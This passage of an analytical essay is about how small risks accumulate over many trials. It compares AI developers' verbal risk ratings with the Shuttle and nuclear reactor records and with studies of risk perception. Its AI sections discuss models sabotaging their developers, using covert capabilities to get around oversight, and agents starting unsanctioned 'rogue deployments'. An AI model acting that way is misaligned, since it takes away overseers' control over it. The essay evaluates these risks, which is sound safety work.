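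In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated four risks in words, without giving a probability or time period for any of them. It rated the risk from sabotage by Anthropic's AI models as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that the models help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from new kinds of weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

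The sabotage rating is also hard to add to a total because it concerns actions that make a later catastrophe more likely. One of Anthropic's examples is sabotage that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half. If that likelihood were 10%, the sabotage would raise it to 15%, so a 1% chance of such sabotage would add 0.05 percentage points to the total.

By August, Anthropic had found a serious error in the February report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so nobody noticed.

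Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap caused real harm. But it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said that other problems of this kind were now more likely.

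This is the kind of failure that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg described. February's argument may have been reasonable for the platforms it considered, but it left out the contractor platforms. Even the most careful estimate of how often the filters fail would not have revealed that they were off there.

The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, the danger that models act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but said its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. In terms of the formula, the company seems to have become less sure that its argument was sound, which is a good reason to raise a rating even though the argument's conclusion stayed about the same. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal documents, and according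 to that review, senior staff disagreed about the decision.

### What "very low" could mean

Verbal ratings such as "very low" don't show whether the risk is changing by a factor of two or a hundred. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 rating was nearly identical, although the models had become much more capable. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the summary had described alignment risk as "low" and the main text had described it as "very low". The mistake would have been easier to notice if the ratings had been numbers, such as 1% and 0.1%.

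Other fields have assigned numbers to such words, but the numbers differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Anthropic presumably means something far smaller by "very low".

The table gives the cumulative risk for four readings of "very low". It treats the rating as the risk of catastrophe from one company over six months and assumes the risk stays the same for ten years. The last column assumes six companies each run that risk independently.

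| Meaning of "very low" | One company, ten years | Six companies, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 18% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

To keep the total risk from six companies under 1% over a decade, "very low" would have to mean less than about 1 in 12,000 per company every six months. Two readers could both endorse the rating even if one took it to mean "under 1%" and the other "under 1 in 10,000", although the first would be accepting a likely catastrophe within the decade and the second almost no risk of one.

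The uncertainty grows when an assessment multiplies several verbal estimates. The LessWrong essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic's August report does this. Anthropic considers misalignment it already knows about, hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and the chance that nobody stops the harm in time, using terms such as "low" and "somewhat low" as the values.

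For example, Anthropic considers severe hidden misalignment that affects behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", and thinks it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. Suppose that such misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless somebody stopped it. If "very unlikely" means 5% and the chance of failing to stop the catastrophe is 40%, the risk is 2%. If the figures are instead 0.1% and 20%, the risk is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. These estimates differ by a factor of 100, and even the lower one is about six times the limit of 1 in 29,900.

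Much of the argument also depends on the single claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", Anthropic's term for the ability to deliberately get around its oversight. The essay points out that many of the other claims treat a lack of evidence of dangerous behaviour as evidence that there is none, which works only if models can't hide it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the claim about covert capabilities is false, and that the risk would then be 1%. This possibility alone would contribute a risk of 1 in 2,000, about 15 times the limit. The essay calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy" but welcomes the attempt to formalise them. Formalising them at least lets outsiders see which claim matters most.

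### Outside reviews

In the automated research section of its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to take over research and so posed very little risk of this kind. The evaluation group METR agreed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk was very low, but found the evidence for this inadequate.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. METR pointed out that 16 such answers are compatible with any probability from 0% to 50%, and recommended adding an option such as "less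 than 1%", which would be closer to "very low".

Five of the 16 employees had at first given higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. But one of them never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully replacing researchers, for example if it ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

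METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and people had used the model for months without credible reports of it doing so. The lack of reports is good evidence about an ability, since many users would have liked to automate research and would have noticed if they could. It is much weaker evidence about rare misbehaviour, which might appear in only one of a billion conversations. Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability are therefore among the strongest available, but they become unusable as models improve. In February, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out dangerous research ability was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

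That difficulty was more visible by November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers can only partly check such conclusions. A related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions.

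METR also assessed several companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR considered whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it hard to shut down.

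The report gives no probabilities, so it can't provide a term for a cumulative total. But it covers several companies and their internal use, which makes it closer to what such a total needs than a test of one model. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to shut down in the following months and planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's independence was limited, since any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered both hard to defend and of little relevance to its main assessment.

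### Should assessors give numbers?

The nonprofit SaferAI's framework, by Campos and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project's plan for the government to average outside assessors' estimates both need risks stated as numbers. Nobody can add up "low" and "very low" or check whether the total is under a ceiling.

Numerical estimates also make disagreements visible. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. They might all call it "low", which would hide the decision about how much weight to give the most worried assessor. With numbers, the government would have to make that decision openly, because the average estimate is 3.7%, well above the AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1%, while the middle estimate is exactly at the cap.

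The case against numerical estimates is that they can look far more reliable than they are. An assessor may produce "0.003%" by multiplying guesses, and readers may treat it like an engineering measurement. Official numbers can also be far from the truth, as NASA's early estimates for the Space Shuttle were, and Koessler and colleagues warned that companies would have a reason to produce low figures. Anthropic's policy asks for a "strong argument" that a danger is under control instead of a probability below some limit, because the company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a risk threshold has been passed.

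This objection is a strong argument against false precision but a weak one against using numbers at all. An assessor who is very unsure can give a range, such as 0.01% to 1%, which is more honest than a word that hides the same range. Readers can then use each company's range to see how uncertain the total is. In 2024, after failing to predict how close its models were to certain thresholds, Anthropic wrote that numerical predictions might become necessary.

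A numerical estimate is much better evidence that a risk is too high than that it is low enough. If an assessor puts a release's risk at 1%, the release would exceed a limit of 1 in 29,900 even if the true risk were a hundred times smaller. But if the assessor puts the risk at one in a million, even a small chance of a mistake in the reasoning can push the true risk over the limit. A regulator could therefore reasonably block a release because of a rough estimate, but should not approve one just because its developer has calculated a very small risk.

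## What happened when other industries repeated a small risk many times?

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. In 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, NASA lost two Shuttles with everyone on board, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003. Nuclear power reactors have run for a combined total of more than 14,000 years, and a handful of their cores have melted. In both fields, experts published risk estimates in advance, so we can compare them with what happened.

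### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, he pointed out that management's figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

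If the chance of losing a Shuttle on each flight is 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance of losing at least one in 135 flights is 0.135%. If it is 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the chance is 74%. The chance of losing two or more is less than one in a million on management's estimate and 39% on the engineers'.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) lists several other estimates from the Shuttle's years in service. The table applies each one to all 135 flights.

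| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss | Average number of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.135% | 0.001 |
| Wiggins, 1982 (lowest) | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 0.01 |
| Wiggins, 1982 (highest) | 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 0.1 |
| NASA analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 44% | 0.6 |
| NASA analysis, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 64% | 1.0 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 74% | 1.4 |
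| Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 98% | 3.9 |

There were two losses, or 1 in 67.5 flights. The closest estimates were the engineers' and Weatherwax's, both made before or just after the first accident. Weatherwax relied more on past data than Wiggins, whose figures came from engineering judgment.

A NASA safety officer had also found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman found it unclear whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

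Before Challenger, the Shuttle's flight record could hardly have shown whether the engineers' estimate of the risk per flight (1 in 100) or management's (1 in 100,000) was closer to the truth. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% on the engineers' figure and almost 100% on management's. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights is 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on management's, so the accident was nearly 900 times as likely if the engineers were right.

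Another warning was that hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. In one case, the gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a "safety factor" of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Engineers would call that a design failure even though the bridge was still standing.

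Inspectors made similar allowances for the main engines. They had originally approved a part only if two samples had run without failure for twice as long as the part would need to run. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, they halved the required time, and later stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman thought such changes were made to keep to the launch schedule, because engineers couldn't meet the original standards fast enough.

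Feynman found no such decline in the Shuttle's flight software, and rated NASA's checking of it as "of the highest quality". But *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that more than 300 errors remained in the software at the time of the Challenger accident, and that programmers spent the next 25 years finding them. One of these errors had been present on at least 24 flights. It could have cut off fuel to the control jets, but only during a rare emergency in which several engines failed, so no flight had revealed it.

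### A risk that moved in steps

In 2011 NASA used what it had learned from 30 years of flights to estimate how dangerous the earlier ones had been. It put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12, far above even the engineers' estimate. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper's account of the study, which gives slightly higher figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. By the end of the programme the risk had fallen to 1 in 90.

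On these figures, NASA had an 89% to 94% chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights. If all 110 later flights had carried only the final risk of 1 in 90, the newspaper's figures would give an average of 3.8 losses over the whole programme. The chance of losing two or fewer would then be about 25%, so NASA, which lost two, may have been somewhat lucky. The reconstruction may also be too pessimistic, because analysts who know what destroyed those two Shuttles will naturally give those causes a lot of weight.

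The risk fell unevenly. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the NASA paper behind these figures, reports that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. Redesigns after Challenger cut it by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues, and further improvements followed. Then, starting with flight STS-88, the risk rose by about 80%. NASA had stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive, and more pieces of foam began to hit the Shuttle. A piece of foam destroyed Columbia. Changes after that accident lowered the risk by about 35%.

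A single constant p can match the total number of losses and still be badly wrong for particular flights. Applying the final risk of 1 in 90 to the first 25 flights gives a 24% chance of losing at least one Shuttle, instead of about 90%. Applying the early risk of 1 in 10 to all 135 flights gives an expected 13 or 14 losses.

Other rockets improved more steadily, perhaps because they failed more often. Benjamin and colleagues found that 28% of early launches failed across 19 launch systems worldwide, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. For the systems they studied most closely, the risk typically halved after about 40 flights, which they attribute to a policy of fixing each unexpected problem as soon as its cause became clear. The Shuttle's 24 early successes gave NASA much less reason to change anything, even though the seals were eroding. A technology therefore doesn't necessarily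 get safer just because people keep using it without an accident.

### Predicted and observed core melts

Nuclear engineers measure exposure in reactor-years, each equal to one reactor operating for one year. Core damage frequency, usually stated per reactor-year, is how often engineers expect a reactor's core to overheat badly enough to be seriously damaged. The worst form of this damage is a core melt, which can release a large amount of radioactivity if the barriers around the core also fail.

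The first full prediction came from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). American reactors of the type it covered had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, far too few to measure the risk directly. Sixty people therefore spent three years working out which combinations of failures could melt a core, such as a burst cooling pipe followed by a breakdown of the emergency cooling. They added up the chances of these combinations and estimated 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, within about a factor of five either way.

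*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) compared such predictions with the accident record. It counted 14,766 reactor-years worldwide up to the end of 2011 and four core melts in power reactors: Dumfries in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). That is about one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, more than five times the predicted rate. Because there were so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548.

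At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was 52%, but the chance of four or more was only 0.7%.

The result depends on what counts as an accident. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, but Rose and Sweeting counted them once because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Counting them separately would raise the observed rate to about 1 in 2,500. Rose and Sweeting also left out accidents at military and experimental reactors. Benjamin and colleagues, who counted up to the end of 2012, left out the small accident at Dumfries in Scotland as well. They counted three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, a rate of about 1 in 5,000. The predicted rate would produce at least three accidents about 4% of the time, so leaving out Dumfries makes the prediction look doubtful rather than clearly wrong.

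The *Reactor Safety Study* also covered only American reactors, and the American record is only weak evidence against its estimate. Three Mile Island is the only American accident on Rose and Sweeting's list, and American reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years. At the predicted rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was 17%. The evidence that core melts are more common than predicted is strong only when the American estimate is applied to reactors worldwide.

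Benjamin and colleagues concluded that, of the three accidents, only Fukushima came from a type of risk the analysts had considered. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to tell what was happening, a problem the study hadn't included. At Chernobyl, the operators' own actions set off the accident, and risk analyses at the time didn't cover such errors. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction. The study seems to have been roughly right about the dangers it included, but the ones it left out made the total risk several times larger. Similarly, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the Shuttle's real risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed analysis at that time would have found.

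### Should old and new reactors share one rate?

Rose and Sweeting's calculation assumes that every reactor has always had the same chance of a core melt. Reactor designers object that this groups early British and Soviet designs with modern ones, and that operators have learned from each accident. In *The Second Nuclear Era*, Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues (1984) concluded that changes after Three Mile Island had made a core melt three to six times less likely in the type of reactor that most American utilities use.

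Splitting the record gives this some support. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000. Only Fukushima happened in the next 11,000 or so, so the observed rate fell by a factor of five or six, in line with the 1984 estimate. But if the underlying rate had never changed, at least two of three accidents would still fall that early about 17% of the time. Including Dumfries, which happened even earlier, lowers the chance of such a pattern to 6%. The evidence therefore suggests improvement, but four accidents are too few to establish it.

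Rose and Sweeting looked for a trend in smaller accidents, which are more common. In one list, the accident rate fell from about 1 in 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. A shorter list of more serious events showed no clear learning after the first few hundred reactor-years. Both lists are incomplete because the International Atomic Energy Agency makes its reports of such events public for only 12 months. *How safe is nuclear power* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) argues that a better estimate would require the agency to be more open. The United States had about three and a half times as many known accidents as expected from its reactor-years, and Rose and Sweeting couldn't tell whether its reactors were worse or its reporting was better.

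Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette compiled a larger set of more than 200 nuclear events (Hakner, 2016, *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*). In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley and colleagues estimated that 0.25% to 0.35% of reactors had an event in 2014, or 1 to 1.4 events a year worldwide. That is about ten times Rose and Sweeting's rate for core melts, because most of the events were far less serious.

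*Of disasters and dragon kings* (2017) found a separate class of runaway disasters, which are extremely large and have different origins from other accidents. We therefore can't reliably estimate the chance of a disaster by assuming that it is a fixed fraction of smaller accidents, and a fall in minor incidents is only weak evidence that the worst accidents are becoming rarer.

There is also a good reason to count the old designs. People tend to call a design outdated after it has failed, and if they then remove both the design and the accident from the record, the remaining reactors will always look safe. A fair comparison would choose the reactors before looking at the accidents. Nobody would build another Chernobyl today, but someone did think it safe enough to operate, and the record shows how often such judgments have been wrong.

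### Weinberg's argument about large numbers

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory for 18 years, accepted the prediction of 1 in 20,000 but thought the risk was still too high. He wrote in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* that such a risk is acceptable for a company with a single reactor. But some planners in the 1970s expected the world to build as many as 10,000 large reactors, and at that rate one would melt down every two years on average.

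The table shows the average time between core melts for different numbers of reactors. It uses the 1975 prediction, Rose and Sweeting's observed rate, and the one-in-a-million target Weinberg mentioned for a future type of reactor.

| Reactors | At 1 in 20,000 | At 1 in 3,700 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 years | 37 years | 10,000 years |
| 443 | 45 years | 8 years | 2,260 years |
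| 1,000 | 20 years | 4 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 4 months | 100 years |

Weinberg expected only about a quarter of these accidents to badly breach the building around the reactor. He was less worried about the number of people they would harm than about whether the public would put up with them. "TV converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere," Weinberg wrote in *Nuclear Energy* in 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island. If the industry grew a hundredfold, it would have to make each reactor about a hundred times safer to keep accidents as rare as before.

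Weinberg's example of an industry that had managed this was aviation. Around 1960, the Swedish engineer Bo Lindstrom calculated that if air travel kept growing and the accident rate per passenger mile stayed the same, there would be several serious crashes a day by about 2000. Each passenger would be as safe per mile as before, but so many crashes would make people lose confidence in flying. This didn't happen because flying became much safer per mile, though Weinberg thought people had also grown used to occasional crashes.

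One objection is that a hundred times as many reactors would also produce a hundred times as much electricity. If one core melt is acceptable for every 20,000 reactor-years of power, it is just as acceptable when it happens every two years as when it happens every 200. This is a reasonable way to think about accidents that a society can pay for and recover from. Weinberg's answer depends on a prediction about public opinion, which is hard to test. By 1984, American utilities had cancelled 58 reactors and had ordered no new ones since 1978, but the orders had stopped the year before the Three Mile Island accident.

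The objection fails for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to benefit from the later units. Weinberg's conclusion therefore applies more strongly to the worst risks from AI than it did to nuclear power.

Weinberg also admitted he had been too comfortable before Three Mile Island. Western power reactors and the US Navy's reactors had together run for about 1,500 reactor-years without a meltdown, and he thought this nearly confirmed that the risk was no higher than 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. By the rule of three, that record rules out only risks above about 1 in 500.

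### What carries over to AI models

Estimates of the risk from AI are probably also too low if they cover only dangers people have thought of. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that engineers should add a safety margin for what they have missed, as they already do for cost and weight. If a developer's estimates are too low by a factor of five, as similar estimates would have been for the Shuttle, 300 releases that each appear to meet the limit of 1 in 29,900 would have a total risk of 4.9% instead of 1%.

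The right margin for AI could be larger or smaller. Benjamin and colleagues found that the early risk of the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers had developed in a great hurry, was about ten times what the known dangers would explain. The known dangers explained almost all of the early risk of the American Delta rocket, because engineers had built it from an older rocket and replaced the parts that failed. AI companies also build on their earlier models, which should help them find some flaws, but they are competing to release new models quickly.

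Averages from the Shuttle and reactor records are more useful than an average over AI releases would be. NASA flew the same few vehicles repeatedly, and a reactor changed little from one year to the next. AI models change much more between releases as they gain new abilities.

NASA and the nuclear industry also had time to respond to accidents. NASA flew no Shuttles for 32 months after Challenger, and seven years passed between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At 30 releases a year, AI companies would release 80 models in 32 months. No AI company can halt releases across the whole industry the way NASA could ground every Shuttle.

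NASA and the nuclear industry survived their failures and learned from them. Major improvements to the Shuttle came only after an accident killed a crew. If losing one Shuttle had meant the end of humanity, humanity would have had only a 6% to 11% chance of reaching the 26th flight, and nobody would have made the changes that brought the risk down to 1 in 90.

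## How well do people judge accumulated risk?

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's engineers and managers disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about the risk of one Shuttle flight. Even if they had agreed, they might have misjudged the risk of the whole programme, because people find it hard to see how a small risk adds up over many repetitions.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. People judged the series too much by the chance of each event in it, so they underestimated the chance that at least one event would happen and overestimated the chance that all of them would. For example, seven tries at a 10% chance succeed at least once 52% of the time, but someone who focuses on the 10% might prefer a single bet with a 50% chance.

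People expect too few disasters from a long series of risks and are too confident that every step will go well, so the series looks safer to them than it is.

### How people do the calculation

One explanation is that people average the risks. In *Is there something special with probabilities?*, Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) ran three experiments with 40, 40 and 36 students. In one task, a whisky production line had four steps, each with its own chance of an error, and students estimated the chance of at least one error in the final product. If the chances are 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, the correct answer is 7.8%. Adding the four chances gives 8%, which is close, but averaging them gives only 2%.

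Before training, most students' answers looked like averages. In the first experiment, students then practised on 60 problems and saw the correct answer after each one. Most of those estimating the chance of at least one error switched to adding the risks, and some reported a fixed share of the sum, such as 80%, to avoid answers that were too high. Across all versions of the task, the typical error fell from 23 percentage points to 9.

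Other people add the risks together from the start. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) describes four studies by Doyle (1997) in which people estimated the chance of a natural hazard or an unwanted pregnancy over periods from one month to several decades. In one problem, a house had a 0.5% chance of damage each year, so its chance of being damaged at least once in 50 years was 22%. The most common method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which gives 25%. With larger risks, this method led some people to answers above 100%.

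In Doyle's studies, 16% of people given the hazard problems and 28% of those given the contraceptive problems made a more serious mistake, which was failing to see that the chance of at least one event rises steadily with time. Someone who assumes that the risk over 50 years is still 0.5% underestimates it by a factor of 44, while someone who multiplies 0.5% by 50 overestimates it by only about an eighth. Nobody in the studies used the correct method to find the chance of at least one event.

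These results conflict on whether people underestimate or overestimate cumulative risk, perhaps because different people make opposite mistakes. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) write in *Narrative visualizations* that people underestimate it on average, but that this average may combine a group that severely underestimates it with one that slightly overestimates it. They base this on a flood study by De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues, *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*.

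Results were similarly mixed in an online quiz that asked about 4,800 people to guess the risk of exposure to COVID-19 at events of different sizes. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* reports that their guesses were only 2.5 percentage points too low on average, but many were far too low and many others far too high. The small average error therefore doesn't mean that most people understood the risk.

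### One car trip or 40,000

In the 1970s, about 1 in 3.5 million car trips in the United States ended in a fatal accident, and about 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), argued that most drivers didn't wear seat belts partly because such odds were too low to worry about. Each safe trip also rewarded drivers for not wearing one. But the average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1%, and of at least one disabling injury about 33%.

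One study gave 79 people, mostly students, one of two descriptions of the risk of driving. One group read the odds for a single trip, and the other read the odds for 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving. In the single-trip group, 10% expected the information to change how often they wore a seat belt. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

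The numbers may not fully explain this difference, because the single-trip group also read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". The study also measured what people expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that years of safe trips might erode the new attitude.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers supports the idea that people ignore risks below some level. Players in a farming game could insure against five hazards that would each cost them the same amount on average. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing the whole farm, but 73% insured against a 25% chance of a much smaller loss.

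*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports three studies of how people perceive flood risk. In two of them, people who were told the risk for a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who were told the risk for one year.

### Choices with real money

In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) tested whether describing a risk over a longer period changes people's choices. In the first of six experiments, 1,076 people chose 15 times between paying $0.45 and taking a 1% risk of losing $45. Half saw the 1% figure, and the others saw the equivalent 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. To make the choices matter, the researchers picked about one participant in 100 at random to play for real money, starting with $95.

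In the first round, 58% of people who saw the 1% figure paid to avoid the risk, compared with 70% of those who saw the 26% figure. The other experiments framed the same kind of choice as a decision about buying flood insurance. The 30-year figure raised purchases by 15 percentage points among 2,076 people in the second experiment and by 12.5 points among 1,051 in the third. Among 1,019 people from flood-prone counties, the increase was only 6 points, perhaps because 72% of those who saw the annual figure already bought insurance.

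Earlier studies had suggested that people pay less attention to a stated probability once they have experience of their own, and these participants learned after every round whether a loss had occurred. The researchers predicted that the 30-year figure would still lead more people to insure, and this effect generally lasted through all 15 rounds. In the flood-prone group, however, it disappeared in the round immediately after a simulated flood. The figure had persuaded more people to insure, and insured people tended to drop their insurance right after a flood.

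This is stronger evidence than the seat-belt study because the samples were much larger, the two groups differed only in the figure they saw, and some choices had real consequences. But playing 15 rounds in one sitting is very different from living for years without a flood.

### Making the calculation easier

People can calculate cumulative risk fairly well if someone breaks the problem into steps. McCloy and colleagues gave 37 people problems such as one about an infection that strikes 30% of a village each year. Everyone worked through three years one at a time, but only some were asked about the villagers who were still healthy. For example, after working out that 700 of 1,000 villagers avoid the infection in the first year, they were asked how many of those 700 also avoid it in the second. They averaged 22 correct answers out of 24, compared with 15 for the others.

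In a second experiment, 58 students estimated how many people would fall ill from a toxic fruit, and the same kind of question again helped them. Students in both experiments worked on paper with as much time as they needed. The results therefore show that people can learn the method, but not that they would use it when they read a risk figure in the news.

Changing percentages into counts of people, such as "30 out of every 100 people", made no reliable difference. This was surprising, because earlier research had found that such counts help people work out from a medical test how likely someone is to have a disease. For cumulative risk, keeping track of who is still unharmed seems to matter more.

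Juslin and colleagues replaced the percentages with a score that people could add. A 50% risk scores 100, and two such risks in a row score 200, which corresponds to a combined risk of 75%. The score is the cumulative hazard in different units. After 30 practice problems, students who used the score made almost no errors. But they gave their answers as scores too, so the experiment doesn't show that they knew what chance a score of 200 represents.

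Fansher and colleagues also point out that a large cumulative risk can seem implausible to people who know how small each part is. They tested pictures that explained, step by step, the risk of COVID-19 at a Thanksgiving dinner. In a follow-up study, they found that such pictures increased trust by making people feel they understood the figures.

Their own example shows how easily the arithmetic goes wrong. It gave a 40% risk that at least one person at a dinner of ten is infected when 4% of the community is infected, which is ten times 4%. If infections are independent, the risk is 33.5%.

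### Can a long period mislead?

Any constant risk looks large over a long enough period. Even a risk of 0.01% a year accumulates to 63% over 10,000 years. Someone could therefore alarm people by choosing the longest period that sounds reasonable, or reassure them by choosing a single day.

In most of Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, the insurance cost exactly as much as the average loss, so buying it was not clearly better than taking the risk. In one version it cost nearly three times the average loss, and the 30-year figure still raised purchases by about as much. Some people may gladly pay extra to avoid a large loss, but the longer period may have led others to accept a bad deal.

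Their fifth experiment, with 1,081 people, varied the period while keeping the risk at 1% a year.

| Period | Chance of at least one flood | Share buying insurance in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 56% |
| 5 years | 5% | 70% |
| 10 years | 10% | 72% |
| 30 years | 26% | 73% |
| 200 years | 87% | 72% |

The 87% figure persuaded hardly more people than the 5% figure, which makes sense because the yearly risk was the same. People responded differently to the annual figure. In the last experiment, a larger probability did increase purchases, but people paid less attention to its size when the period was longer. The experiments therefore give little support to the fear that alarm keeps growing as the period gets longer, although even five years was enough to change many people's choices.

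The usual reply to the objection is to give both the annual and the 30-year figure. In the flood-prone sample, Chaudhry and colleagues compared 745 people who saw one figure or both. Over all 15 rounds, people bought insurance 65% of the time if they saw the annual figure, 70% if they saw the 30-year figure and 68% if they saw both. If people had used the 30-year figure only to guess the annual one, those who saw both would have bought insurance only 65% of the time. But the differences are small, and they were statistically significant only when the analysis pooled all the rounds. That analysis appears to treat 15 choices by one person as if they came from 15 people.

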